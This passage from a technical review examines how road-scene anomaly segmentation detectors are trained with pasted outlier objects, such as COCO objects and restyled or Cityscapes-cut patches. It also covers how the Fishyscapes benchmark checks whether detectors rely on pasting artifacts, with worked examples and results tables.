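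Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, started from a different kind of network, Mask2Former, which proposes whole regions and then classifies each one. Region $n$ has a probability $P_{n,k}$ for class $k$ and a mask $M_n$ that gives each pixel's degree of membership. The score of class $k$ at a pixel adds up the regions' votes, and the anomaly score (RbA stands for "rejected by all") is high when no class gets many:

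$$L_k=\sum_n P_{n,k}M_n,\qquad \text{RbA}=-\sum_{k=1}^{19}\tanh(L_k)$$

The loss on pasted pixels is $\max(0,\alpha-\text{RbA})^2$ with $\alpha=5$. The votes can't be negative, so RbA is never above zero and the loss never reaches zero. The loss therefore keeps pushing all the class scores down, which explains why Nayal and colleagues found that any positive $\alpha$ worked about equally well.

The measures change together. For example, suppose a network with three classes gives a pixel on a pasted laptop scores of (6, 1, 0) for road, car and person before training and (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) afterwards.

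Before training, the exponentials are 403.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 407.1. The highest probability is 403.4/407.1 = 0.991, so the network classifies the laptop as road with very high confidence. The free energy is −log 407.1 = −6.01. After training, the exponentials are 1.65, 1.22 and 1.11, which add up to 3.98. The highest probability falls to 1.65/3.98 = 0.415, and the free energy rises to −log 3.98 = −1.38.

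| Measure | Before | After | Direction of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.991 | 0.415 | Down to 0.333 |
| Entropy loss | 3.68 | 1.11 | Down to 1.10 |
| Free energy | −6.01 | −1.38 | Up |
| Abstention factor $a$ | 36.1 | 1.9 | Down |
| RbA, if these were its class scores | −1.76 | −0.76 | Up to 0 |

"Road" is still the most probable class after training, so the segmentation map hasn't changed and only the anomaly score shows that something is wrong. In a real network the scores are larger, and the "before" pixel would already nearly meet PEBAL's threshold of −6.

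### Did pasting improve on whole photographs?

The ablation by Tian and colleagues, which adds the parts of PEBAL step by step, doesn't answer this. Every version used AnomalyMix, and only the loss changed. The results are for the Lost and Found test photographs:

| Loss | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, with an extra class | 69.0% | 8.0% |
| Energy only | 70.2% | 8.9% |
| Abstention only, with a fixed penalty | 72.7% | 3.8% |
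| Energy and abstention | 77.2% | 1.2% |
| The same, plus terms for smooth and sparse detections | 78.3% | 0.8% |

On the same photographs, Tian and colleagues measured 71.2% AP and 6.0% FPR95 for the detector of Chan and colleagues, which used an entropy loss and whole photographs. These results are slightly better than those in the table's entropy row, which used pasted objects. The comparison is imperfect because PEBAL fine-tunes only the last block of the network, while Chan and colleagues fine-tuned all of it. Still, it provides no evidence that pasting alone helped, and most of PEBAL's advantage here seems to come from its loss.

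Liu and colleagues trained a detector with an entropy loss on pasted objects and compared it with the whole-photograph detector. On the public images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, AP was 52.1% with pasted objects and 41.3% with whole photographs. On the ten public images of RoadAnomaly21, it was 60.8% with pasted objects and 80.1% with whole photographs. The hidden test images show the same reversal between PEBAL and the detector of Chan and colleagues. Ten images are very few, and Liu and colleagues' two detectors also differ in which of their layers were trained. Still, pasting appears to help where the street resembles Cityscapes and to hurt where it doesn't. A network trained with outliers only against Cityscapes backgrounds may learn a contrast with those backgrounds, which would explain this pattern.

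The objection that whole photographs damage the known classes finds little support. Liu and colleagues measured a loss in segmentation accuracy of 0.95 points for the whole-photograph detector and 1.27 points for PEBAL. (Tian and colleagues reported losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points for PEBAL.)

Tian and colleagues also varied how many COCO categories supplied the pasted objects. PEBAL reached an average AP of 53.6% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found with a single category, which could be as irrelevant as clocks or dining tables, and 57.9% with 75% of the categories. Free energy without any outlier training scored about 16% on the public images, so one category provided most of the gain. In the image-classification experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, variety mattered a great deal.

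The network clearly did not memorise a list of unknown categories. It may have learned a general idea of "none of the known classes", which any object outside those classes could teach it. It may also have learned to detect the seams left by pasting, which look the same whether the object is a clock or a table. But detecting seams would not by itself have produced the 37-point gain on Lost and Found, where the obstacles are real.

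Liu and colleagues trained on unedited COCO photographs as well as pasted objects. In the unedited photographs, the object counts as unknown and its own background as known. An additional contrastive loss pulls together the internal features of pixels with the same label and pushes apart those of pixels with different labels. Style and seams become less useful as cues because the object and background in an unedited photograph come from the same camera and have no seam between them.

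When the contrastive loss used only street images with pasted objects, AP was 77.8% on the public RoadAnomaly21 images and 62.6% on RoadAnomaly. Adding the unedited photographs raised AP to 88.6% and 71.6%. On Fishyscapes Static, where the test objects are pasted, AP rose only from 91.2% to 92.5%. So the unedited photographs helped most where the test images had no pasting seams and came from unfamiliar cameras. They also contained many new backgrounds, which may account for part of the gain.

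### ADE20K objects in DenseHybrid

Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *DenseHybrid*, pasted content from ADE20K instead. Their detector combines the free energy with a separate outlier head like the one in the group's earlier work. If the head gives a pixel the probability $P_{out}$ of being unknown, the anomaly score is

$$s = \log P_{out} + E$$

Training raises both terms on pasted pixels. For the laptop pixel, if the head outputs 0.9 both times, the score rises from −6.11 to −1.49, and nearly all of the change comes from the free energy.

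Grcić and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on the public Fishyscapes images:

| Anomaly score | Lost and Found, AP / FPR95 | Static, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier head | 42.9% / 42.1% | 47.8% / 41.6% |
| Free energy | 60.5% / 7.4% | 54.2% / 6.2% |
| Both | 63.8% / 6.1% | 60.0% / 4.9% |

The head, the part trained directly to detect pasted pixels, did worse on both sets. Liu and colleagues found something similar. When they trained their module as an independent classifier instead of passing its output through the segmentation network's own class scores, AP on Lost and Found fell from 56.9% to 32.6%.

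A tempting explanation is that a separate classifier learns insertion cues, while a score based on the known classes has to use evidence about those classes. The Static column argues against the simplest version of this. A head that had learned to spot pasting should do especially well on pasted test objects, and this one didn't. (The blending in Fishyscapes Static may hide some of the cues it had learned.)

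The street images matter as well as the pasted objects. For the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, Grcić and colleagues trained on three street datasets and reached an AP of 78.0% on RoadAnomaly21. Liu and colleagues list an AP of 42.1% for a version that used a different network and was trained only on Cityscapes.

### Changing how DenseHybrid pastes

In *Synthetic outlier generation for anomaly detection in autonomous driving*, Bikandi, Velez and colleagues (2023) studied how outliers are pasted. They write that half of the pasted outliers in the original DenseHybrid were plain rectangles, and the others consisted of a couple of labelled classes from an ADE20K image. They made a small change to the loss and then tried six changes to the pasting, first one at a time and then together.

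Their test used SHIFT, a set of computer-rendered street scenes. They trained only on images without pedestrians, then treated pedestrians as the unknown objects.

| Change to the pasting | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 21.1% |
| Paste only below the horizon | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Remove ADE20K images with known classes | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| No rectangles | 20.7% | 19.9% |
| Make the object slightly transparent | 18.7% | 20.1% |
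| Match its colours to the street image | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| Blur its edges | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| All six | 34.0% | 7.7% |

Pasting objects below the horizon gave the largest gain in AP. The test objects were pedestrians, who are always in the lower part of the image, so this change put the training objects where the test objects were. That is useful if unknown objects really do appear there, but the gain doesn't show that the network recognised them any better. Bikandi and colleagues left this step out on StreetHazards, where some unknown objects are higher up.

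The three changes that hide the insertion (transparency, colour matching and blurring) each lowered AP slightly when applied alone, but also reduced false alarms. Together, the six changes raised AP by 14.8 points, more than twice the sum of their separate effects (6.9 points). This may be because a network can use several cues to detect an insertion, so removing only one changes little. For example, if the edge is blurred, the network can still use the colours. This explanation is a guess, because the combined effect on FPR95 is no larger than the sum of the separate effects, and the table doesn't include combinations of two or three changes.

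On StreetHazards, the new loss and four of the changes raised AP from 31.4% to 37.4%. Both test sets are computer-rendered and the pasted objects are photographs, so colour matching may matter more than it would on real streets.

### Edges, placement, scale and frozen layers

The mask $\mathbf{m}$ contains only zeros and ones, so the pasted object has a sharp edge exactly where the label changes from "known" to "unknown". A real lens and sensor would blur this edge slightly.

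Random placement stops the network from learning that unknown objects always appear in one part of the image, but it also produces floating objects, and the network can learn to rely on the floating instead. Liu and colleagues had no rule about what a pasted object may cover, so a laptop can hide half a car. This is less of a problem because real objects also hide parts of each other.

Random scale keeps a detector from learning to recognize outliers by their size, as the Zagreb group's first detector probably did because its patches were all the same size. But the size of a pasted object then doesn't depend on its distance, so a clock near the horizon can be as large as a truck.

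Freezing part of the network limits what it can learn from any of these cues. Layers trained only on ordinary street images haven't been trained to respond specifically to paste seams, and they can't learn to while frozen. They do respond to edges in general, so the protection is incomplete. Liu and colleagues freeze the entire segmentation network but attach a new module with 31 million parameters, which is large enough to learn a shortcut. In *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, Rai, Cermelli and colleagues freeze only Mask2Anomaly's encoder, which extracts features from the image. They train the rest on pasted objects, with a loss that penalizes the network when the gap between the anomaly scores of pasted and street pixels falls below a set minimum.

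Nayal and colleagues pasted the fewest objects. They drew 300 COCO images once, used the same set throughout training and added an object to only one street image in ten, which comes to about 3,200 pasted objects over 2,000 training steps of 16 images each. Raising the share to four images in ten didn't improve detection on RoadAnomaly and lowered segmentation accuracy by about a point.

They also compared fine-tuning different layers. The first row below shows the same network trained without pasted objects. Both test sets contain only real objects.

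| Layers fine-tuned | Share of parameters | RoadAnomaly, AP | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 78.5% | 61.0% |
| Final mask and class layers | 0.21% | 85.4% | 70.8% |
| Transformer decoder, which refines and classifies the regions | 1.93% | 85.1% | 72.6% |
| Pixel decoder, which computes features for each pixel | 4.66% | 75.8% | 69.8% |
| Whole network | 100% | 76.0% | 73.9% |

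The network already performed well without pasting, and fine-tuning the final layers added seven to ten points. Fine-tuning the whole network gave the highest AP on Lost and Found, whose camera set-up matches that of Cityscapes. On RoadAnomaly, which contains web photographs from many cameras, fine-tuning either the whole network or only the pixel decoder gave a lower AP than no outlier training.

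A network would learn low-level cues such as seams and camera style in exactly those layers, so this is some of the best evidence that pasted COCO objects can lead it to learn a shortcut. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the fine-tuned layers may instead have lost features that were useful on unfamiliar roads, and fine-tuning the whole network did improve FPR95 on RoadAnomaly, from 11.8% to 9.5%.

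## The Fishyscapes test for detectors that only notice pasting

The experiments with COCO and ADE20K objects give only indirect evidence of what the detectors learned, because none inserted known objects as a control. *Fishyscapes* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to build such checks into a public benchmark, in order to identify methods that "rather detect processed images than anomalies".

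Two of the Fishyscapes datasets, Static and Lost and Found, stay fixed. Blum and colleagues designed the third, Fishyscapes Web, to change every three months. A script searches the web for recently uploaded images with a transparent background, and they paste the objects into Cityscapes validation images. The only manual step is removing unsuitable images, such as those with decorative borders. Research groups submit their detectors as programs, so Blum and colleagues can run them on later versions of the dataset. A detector gets a score only on versions whose objects appeared online after its submission. Bogdoll and colleagues note that no part of the Web dataset is public, so nobody can train on its objects.

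This prevents a detector from memorising the test objects, but not from learning what pasting looks like in general. To address that, Blum and colleagues used better blending, a known-object control and a comparison with real photographs.

### How the objects are blended in

Each object's size and position are random, within limits. Mammals appear more often in the lower half of the image, and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half. No object covers the visible part of the recording car. Otherwise an object can go anywhere, even a sheep in mid-air in front of a building, because Blum and colleagues wanted every pixel to be about equally likely to be unknown.

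Blum and colleagues first soften the pasted object's outline. They combine object and street with a mask, as in AnomalyMix, but their mask falls gradually from one to zero at the border. If an object has a brightness of 180 and the asphalt around it 80, a hard mask makes the brightness drop by 100 from one pixel to the next. With mask values of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 in between, the brightness passes through 155, 130 and 105. The other steps change the object's appearance. Blum and colleagues used some of them from the start and added the rest in June 2019.

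| Step | Cue it hides | Already in the March 2019 set? |
|---|---|---|
| Soften the edge of the mask | Cut-out outline | Yes |
| Shift the object's brightness towards that of the pixels it covers | Object too bright or too dark | Yes |
| Match its colours to the street image | Foreign colour style | Only by a different method |
| Radial motion blur | Object too sharp for a moving camera | No |
| Depth blur, depending on position | Distant object too sharp | No |
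| Colour noise | Missing sensor noise | Yes |
| Glow | Missing overexposure | No |

Colour matching of this kind usually works by rank. A value higher than 80% of the object's pixels becomes the value higher than 80% of the street image's pixels. Cityscapes images are mostly grey, so this step makes the most visible difference. Radial blur imitates how a camera moving forward smears the scene outwards from the centre of the image.

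None of these steps corrects shadows or the direction of light, which would require a 3D model of the object. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) objected to Fishyscapes for this reason in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. They marked the apparent direction of light on different parts of a Fishyscapes image and found that the light on the pasted object didn't match the light on the street. They argued that software for detecting manipulated photographs can find such mismatches, so an outlier detector might too.

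Their alternative has two parts, StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly. For StreetHazards, they rendered 3D objects together with the street, so the objects have the right light and orientation. For BDD-Anomaly, they took real street photographs, inserted nothing, and treated three rare labelled categories as unknown. Blum and colleagues replied that pictures of varied objects are much easier to find than textured 3D models, and that a fixed collection of objects can't test a detector on the truly unexpected.

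Forensic software can detect pasting, but a segmentation network may not. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) still warns that detectors may learn from mismatches in light, position and scale.

Static may also contain its own cue to pasting. Blum and colleagues add synthetic fog to some of its images so that nobody can find the object by comparing the image with the Cityscapes original. They describe adding the fog only to the known pixels, which would leave the pasted object clear in a foggy street.

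### The change in blending from March to June 2019

Blum and colleagues ran the same detectors on the March and June 2019 Web sets. The detectors whose results changed most use embeddings, the lists of numbers that an inner layer of the segmentation network computes for each small region of the image.

The nearest-neighbour method compares each embedding with the most similar ones from 1,000 Cityscapes training images. A region without a close match gets a high anomaly score. The learned-density method trains a second network to estimate how common an embedding $\mathbf{z}$ is in ordinary Cityscapes images, as a probability density $p(\mathbf{z})$. One version does this at several layers $l$ and keeps the lowest score:

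$$s = \min_l\bigl[-\log p(\mathbf{z}_l) - \overline{N}_l\bigr]$$

Here $\overline{N}_l$ is the average of $-\log p(\mathbf{z}_l)$ over the training data, which puts the layers on a common scale. Because of the minimum, a region gets a high score only if its embedding is rare at every layer.

These methods estimate what is common in Cityscapes without examples of unknown objects. They flag whatever is rare there, including overly sharp outlines and the wrong kind of noise.

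The table gives AP and then FPR95. "Void" is the Cityscapes label for regions outside the known classes, and three of the methods used void regions as examples of unknown content.

| Method | March 2019 | June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned density, lowest score over layers | 78.9% / 9.3% | 41.9% / 47.1% |
| Learned density, weighted average of layers | 73.2% / 6.0% | 40.4% / 26.5% |
| Learned density, one layer | 61.2% / 10.8% | 30.4% / 34.6% |
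| Nearest-neighbour density | 50.4% / 13.7% | 36.5% / 33.1% |
| Void classifier (void as an extra class) | 52.9% / 13.3% | 56.8% / 14.7% |
| Bayesian network (disagreement between randomised runs) | 52.1% / 15.9% | 54.7% / 15.3% |
| Entropy training on void regions | 33.8% / 21.8% | 43.9% / 20.6% |
| Dirichlet network (uncertainty about its own class probabilities) | 27.7% / 93.6% | 43.6% / 78.2% |
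| Softmax entropy | 23.6% / 33.4% | 23.8% / 37.8% |

AP fell for every embedding method but no other method. The best embedding method lost almost half its AP, and its false alarms rose fivefold. Unknown pixels made up 2.6% of the March set and 2.8% of the June set, so rarity can't explain these changes. Blum and colleagues concluded that the embedding methods had been detecting blending artifacts in the March set.

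That is probably right, but the objects changed along with the blending, because the script had collected new ones. The Dirichlet network gained 16 points of AP and entropy training gained 10, so something about the June set made it easier for some methods. New objects alone could explain the whole pattern only if they were harder for every embedding method and no harder for any other method, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. Blending the same objects in both ways and comparing the scores would settle the question.

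Better blending can also remove legitimate evidence that an object is unusual. A real orange crate stays orange in a grey street, and a detector may reasonably respond to its colour. Colour matching would make a pasted crate greyer and so more like its surroundings. Part of the drop in June may therefore come from the objects looking less unusual, as well as from any loss of artifacts.

More importantly for outlier exposure, none of these detectors had trained on pasted foreign objects. The void regions are parts of unedited Cityscapes images, so they have no seams or foreign camera style. The comparison shows that blending artifacts can strongly affect a detector even when its training data contained none. Training would encourage a detector to rely on these artifacts far more if they appeared in every example, always with the label "unknown", but the March and June results don't measure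 whether such a detector does rely on them.

### The known-object control of January 2020

In January 2020, Blum and colleagues began to blend known objects into the Web images as well. They cut cars, people, trucks, buses, trains and bikes out of the Cityscapes training images and removed partly hidden ones by hand. Each test image randomly gets either an unknown object or a known one. The pixels of known objects count as known, so a detector that flags them produces false alarms.

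A worked example shows how the control affects the scores. Suppose inserted objects cover 2.5% of all pixels and that half of these pixels now belong to known objects. (Blum and colleagues don't give the actual proportion.) Take the detector from the earlier calculation about Static, which finds 80% of the unknown pixels and wrongly flags 0.33% of ordinary street pixels. The table compares its precision before the change with two possible outcomes afterwards:

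| Behaviour of the detector | Precision |
|---|---|
| Before the control, with only unknown objects inserted | 86% |
| With the control, treats inserted cars like other street pixels | 75% |
| With the control, flags 80% of the pixels of inserted cars | 43% |

Precision falls even for the detector that passes, because there are fewer unknown pixels to find. A lower score after January 2020 therefore doesn't prove that a detector reacts to pasting. The size of the drop has to be compared with the drop for other detectors.

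The control barely affects FPR95. In this example, a detector that perfectly recognised pasting, and nothing else, would have an AP of about 50% but an excellent FPR95 of 1.2%, because the inserted cars make up so few of the known pixels.

In the 2021 account of the benchmark, Blum and colleagues reported that adding known objects had no effect on the embedding methods. They took this as a sign that the blending of June 2019 had already removed the artifacts these methods were reacting to. Di Biase, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes*, give results for the Web set of October 2020, which includes the control. Four methods have AP values for both June 2019 and October 2020. (For methods with several versions, the October figures are for the best one.)

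| Method | June 2019, no control | October 2020, with control | AP retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 54.7% | 35.8% | 65% |
| Dirichlet network | 43.6% | 30.0% | 69% |
| Learned density | 41.9% | 29.2% | 70% |
| Softmax entropy | 23.8% | 16.6% | 70% |

All four methods lost about a third of their AP, although they work in very different ways. If some had been flagging inserted cars much more than others, the losses should have differed more. A smaller share of unknown pixels is the simplest explanation, and it fits the conclusion about the embedding methods. The new web objects must also have played some part, because the Bayesian network's FPR95 rose from 15.3% to 25.7%, far more than a few inserted cars could cause unless they were very large.

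Methods trained with outliers had mixed results. The Dirichlet network's results varied so much between versions of the Web set that Blum and colleagues suspected it had become too attuned to particular types of object. The Zagreb group's two-head network, the only one here trained on pasted foreign content, came first in October 2020 with an AP of 64.0%. A detector that gave all inserted objects the same score could reach 64% only if unknown objects made up at least 64% of the inserted pixels. So the network probably distinguished the inserted cars from the unknown objects, though perhaps not by category.

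SynBoost, Di Biase and colleagues' detector, was close behind with an AP of 61.3%. It generates a new street image from the predicted class labels and compares it with the original. If the network has labelled a crate as road, the new image shows plain road there. A further network learns to judge the differences, partly from void regions and partly from images generated with deliberately wrong labels. SynBoost therefore achieved an AP near the top without training on pasted foreign objects, which makes it harder to attribute the two-head network's lead to pasting cues.

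In 2019, Blum and colleagues concluded that training on a fixed set of outliers was no better than other approaches on most of their datasets. By December 2020, they had changed their view. The best method on each dataset used some outlier data, and its AP was at least 38% higher in relative terms than that of the best method that used none.

### The comparison with Lost and Found

A detector that relies on blending artifacts should do well on Static and badly on Lost and Found, because real photographs contain no such artifacts. To make the comparison possible, Blum and colleagues relabelled the Lost and Found images. The original labels covered only the objects and a rough outline of the road, so false alarms on buildings would not have counted. They also removed scenes in which the hazard was a child or a bike, since both belong to known classes.

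However, almost every detector has a lower AP on Lost and Found, partly because unknown pixels are rare there. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the objects fill 0.11% of the image on average in the original dataset, compared with 0.83% in BDD-Anomaly.

FPR95 doesn't depend on rarity, so it gives a fairer comparison. None of the methods in this table trained on pasted foreign objects:

| Method | FPR95 on Static | FPR95 on Lost and Found |
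|---|---|---|
| Learned density, lowest score over layers | 17.4% | 47.2% |
| Bayesian network | 15.5% | 38.5% |
| Softmax entropy | 39.8% | 44.8% |
| Void classifier | 19.4% | 22.1% |
| SynBoost | 18.8% | 15.8% |
| Dirichlet network | 84.6% | 47.4% |

The Bayesian network's false alarms rise by 23 points, about twice the increase for the two-head network, so a large increase, like a large drop in AP, isn't a sign that a detector was trained on pasted objects. A large increase could still mean that the test objects' seams had helped the detector on Static. This is quite likely for the learned-density method, whose performance fell so much when the blending improved.

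Object size and scenery are still possible explanations. Blum and colleagues found examples where the Bayesian network and softmax entropy missed small objects entirely. The void classifier raised false alarms where the streets looked different from Cityscapes, and the ordinary segmentation network often misclassified the same places. A fairer test would paste objects of similar size into empty streets from the Lost and Found collection, so that pasting is the main difference.

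Di Biase and colleagues also suggest that pasted objects are easier to detect. When they combined SynBoost's output with simple uncertainty scores, average AP rose from 57% to 62% on the public Static images but fell from 58% to 55% on Lost and Found. They attribute the gain on Static to uncertainty scores detecting the overlaid objects more easily. AP varied by five to nine points between training runs, so these differences are weak evidence.

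### What passing both checks requires

A detector passes the known-object control if it gives high scores to unfamiliar web objects and low scores to a car blended into the street. To pass the comparison with real photographs, it must also find small obstacles on the road without flagging an unfamiliar parking lot. Recognising unknown objects is enough to pass both tests, but a detector could also pass the control by using a shortcut.

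The largest gap in the control is that Blum and colleagues don't place the known objects at random or match their colours, as they do with the web objects. A control car also comes from the Cityscapes camera, whereas a web object may come from any camera or none. The car therefore has the same soft edge, blur and noise as the web objects, but not their odd positions, foreign style or any traces of colour matching. A detector that flagged everything with a foreign style would catch the web objects, ignore the cars and pass the control.

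The control is even easier because the cars come from the Cityscapes training images. Most segmentation networks have already learned to label those cars correctly, so a low anomaly score for one of them may partly reflect memorization.

The comparison with Lost and Found can reveal a detector that relies entirely on camera style, because one camera recorded both the obstacle and the road. The comparison is much less useful for a detector that relies on style for half of its decisions. Such a detector would do well on the Web set and worse on the real images, but so would a sound detector that struggles with small objects.

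A stricter control would take cars from web photographs, insert them by the same steps as the unknown objects, and report their anomaly scores separately. The closest precedent is a 2018 test in which the Zagreb group pasted Vistas objects into Cityscapes images, so the known objects did come from different cameras than the backgrounds.

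## Matching the style of pasted objects to the street camera

A detector could pass the known-object control in Fishyscapes by flagging everything with a foreign style. This shortcut doesn't work in training if the pasted objects match the style of the street. Zhang and colleagues at Bosch restyle COCO objects to look as if the Cityscapes camera had recorded them. In *Self-Supervised Likelihood Estimation with Energy Guidance for Anomaly Segmentation in Urban Scenes*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) avoid the mismatch by cutting their outliers out of Cityscapes itself.

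### Restyling COCO objects

The Bosch group used ISSA, a tool that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Intra- & Extra-Source Exemplar-Based Style Synthesis for Improved Domain Generalization*. Its original purpose was to help segmentation networks cope with unfamiliar weather and places. It works in four steps:

1. Train StyleGAN2, an image generator, on Cityscapes. The generator turns a set of codes and a map of random noise into an artificial street image, and it improves by trying to fool a second network that separates artificial images from photographs.
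2. Freeze the generator and train an encoder to work backwards. Given an image, the encoder finds codes and a noise map from which the generator can reproduce it.
3. During the encoder's training, overwrite a random quarter of the noise map with fresh noise.
4. Feed the generator the noise map of one image and the codes of another.

Each code applies equally at every position in the image, so it can hold the overall colour, contrast and texture, but not the location of anything. The noise map has a separate value for each position, so it can hold the outline of an object. Without the third step, the encoder stores everything in the noise map, and swapping the codes changes nothing visible. The third step makes the map unreliable by overwriting part of it, so the encoder stores the general appearance in the codes instead.

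To restyle a COCO object, Zhang and colleagues take the noise map from the object and the codes from a Cityscapes image:

$$\mathbf{x}^{restyled} = G(\mathbf{w}^{street},\,\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{object})$$

where $G$ is the generator, $\mathbf{w}$ the codes and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ the noise map. ISSA had only seen Cityscapes in training, but it also works on unfamiliar content. Li and colleagues show it reproducing a polar bear.

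The rest of the procedure is close to AnomalyMix. Zhang and colleagues choose unoccluded COCO objects, restyle them and paste them at random into Cityscapes images.

### The top-K loss

Zhang and colleagues fine-tune only the final layer of a DeepLabv3+ network, the layer that turns features into class scores. Other software in the car may share the earlier layers, so they leave those alone. The loss on pasted pixels trains the network to answer "no" to each of the most likely classes:

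$$\mathcal{L}_{ood}=\frac{1}{K\,|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{N}}\;\sum_{k\in\text{top }K(i)}\log\bigl(1+\exp(s\,z_{i,k})\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of pasted pixels, $z_{i,k}$ is the score of class $k$ at pixel $i$, and the inner sum covers only the $K$ classes with the highest scores. The group used $K=5$ and $s=2$, and added this loss, with a small weight, to the ordinary segmentation loss on street pixels.

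For example, suppose a pasted pixel scores 6 for road, 1 for car, 0, −1 and −2 for three other classes, and −3 for the remaining fourteen. The road term is 12.0, the car term is 2.1, and the other seventeen terms add up to 0.9. The average is 0.79 over all 19 classes and 2.99 over the top five. Averaging over the top five gives the road term a weight of one fifth instead of one nineteenth, which helps because "road" is the label networks most often give to unknown objects.

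The choice of $K$ mattered a lot. On the public images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, with the highest class score (the maximum logit) as the measure of familiarity, AP was 52.2% with all 19 classes in the loss, 60.9% with $K=3$, 67.4% with $K=5$ and 63.9% with $K=7$.

### What restyling gained

The main ablation compares plain and restyled COCO objects on the same public images. Each row uses a different method to compute the anomaly score from the network's class scores.

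| Anomaly score based on | AP, plain | AP, restyled | FPR95, plain | FPR95, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 32.3% | 51.2% | 20.8% | 18.0% |
| Entropy | 47.1% | 63.5% | 19.8% | 16.9% |
| Maximum logit | 51.8% | 67.4% | 12.6% | 9.4% |
| Free energy | 52.3% | 69.9% | 11.9% | 8.4% |
| Highest minus lowest class score | 45.0% | 66.3% | 9.1% | 5.7% |

AP rose by 16 to 21 points in all five rows. Each row uses the same class scores in a different way, so the five gains are not independent evidence. Segmentation accuracy on Cityscapes stayed at 80.5% after fine-tuning.

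The gain is about as large as the one from replacing all 19 classes with the top five. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. An effect of 16 points is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

Without any outlier training, the same network reached an AP of 18.8% with the maximum logit. Training with unstyled COCO objects added 33 points, and restyling the objects added another 16. If the network did learn a style shortcut from the unstyled objects, it must also have learned much that helped it detect outliers.

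### A lost shortcut or a closer match to the test images

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as the removal of the style shortcut, which is no help with real obstacles.

The network could have learned this shortcut only if the fixed features that its final layer receives contain information about style. This is plausible, because the features of segmentation networks evidently do depend on style. Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of one such network fell from 70% on Cityscapes to 41% on Swiss streets in rain, fog, snow and darkness. Training on restyled streets raised accuracy on the Swiss streets to 50%.

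But a simpler explanation is that a COCO object in Cityscapes style looks more like the test obstacles, and detectors usually do better when training and test examples are alike. Blum and colleagues note that the Lost and Found photographs come from the same camera set-up as Cityscapes. If this explains the gain, then the gain would be weak evidence about shortcuts.

The two explanations lead to different predictions for other cameras. If restyling helps because the detector stops relying on foreign style, the detector should also improve on web photographs, where one camera recorded both the object and the road. If restyling helps only because it imitates the Cityscapes camera, most of the gain should disappear on those photographs.

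A run without restyling on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web photographs, could have settled this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one. The next best comparison is with PEBAL, which used plain COCO objects and the same type of network. With the free energy as the score, the restyled version's AP was 12 points higher on Lost and Found (70.9% against 58.8%) and one point higher on RoadAnomaly (46.4% against 45.1%). This fits the simpler explanation, but the evidence is weak because PEBAL also has a different loss and FPR95 shows the opposite pattern. PEBAL had slightly fewer false alarms than the restyled version on Lost and Found (4.8% against 5.9%) but more on RoadAnomaly (44.6% against 38.1%).

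Zhang and colleagues blame domain shift for the low scores on RoadAnomaly, where their detector raised false alarms on unfamiliar fences and on a road strewn with small stones. Such errors could hide a benefit from restyling the pasted objects. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) later found support for the domain-shift explanation in *Generalize or Detect?*. Their detector reached an AP of 83.7% on RoadAnomaly when they trained it on objects inpainted into ordinary Cityscapes streets, and 87.6% when they mixed in streets with other styles.

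The best evidence for the shortcut explanation is still the result from Liu and colleagues. Their unedited COCO photographs helped most on unfamiliar cameras, although the new backgrounds may explain part of that gain.

Both explanations are probably partly right, and the ablation can't separate them. A cleaner experiment would give the object and the street the style of a third camera, which would remove the mismatch without imitating the test images. ISSA could do this, since Li and colleagues also used it to transfer styles from web photographs. Pasting unstyled COCO cars into test images would be an even more direct test, because a detector that relies on foreign style should flag them.

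Restyling also introduces a new cue. A generator produces the restyled object, whereas the street around it is an untouched photograph, so the object may carry its own pixel trace. Li and colleagues trained ISSA at 512 by 256 pixels at most, a quarter of the width of a Cityscapes image, so restyled objects may lack fine detail. AP on real obstacles still rose, so the network evidently didn't depend on such a trace for most of its decisions.

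### Outliers cut from other Cityscapes images

Tu and colleagues began by pasting the same patch at different places in a street image. An ordinary segmentation network was much less certain about the patch in some places than in others. Because the patch contained only known classes, they concluded that familiar material can serve as an outlier if it is in the wrong place.

To make a training image from a Cityscapes image, SLEEG cuts ten random rectangles out of other Cityscapes images. In each rectangle, it detects corners, which are points where the brightness changes in more than one direction, and trims the rectangle to the smallest convex polygon that contains them all. It then pastes the polygons into the original image at random positions.

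Some of the pasted material fits its new surroundings. For example, a piece of asphalt may land on a road, and labelling it "unknown" would train the network on a wrong label. SLEEG therefore refines the labels during training. It computes the current anomaly score of every pasted pixel and splits the pixels into two groups at the threshold that minimises the sum of the groups' score variances. Pixels above the threshold keep the label "unknown", and training ignores the rest.

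Suppose six pasted pixels have scores of 1, 2, 2, 7, 8 and 9. A threshold between 2 and 7 splits them into groups with variances of 0.22 and 0.67, or 0.89 in total. The total is 5.75 for a threshold between 7 and 8, and 9.04 for one between 1 and 2. The first total is the lowest, so SLEEG would keep the pixels with scores of 7, 8 and 9. Scores are unreliable early in training, so for the first 6,000 of 40,000 steps SLEEG uses the free energy of the original segmentation network instead.

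The segmentation network stays frozen. A small additional head learns from its features to classify each pixel as an outlier or not and to predict a correction to the free energy. The final anomaly score combines the two outputs.

Tu and colleagues tested the patch shape and the refinement separately. The table gives AP and then FPR95. For the top row, they trained on the regions that Cityscapes labels as void.

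| Training outliers | Lost and Found, public images | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Void regions | 47.3% / 19.3% | 21.3% / 69.1% |
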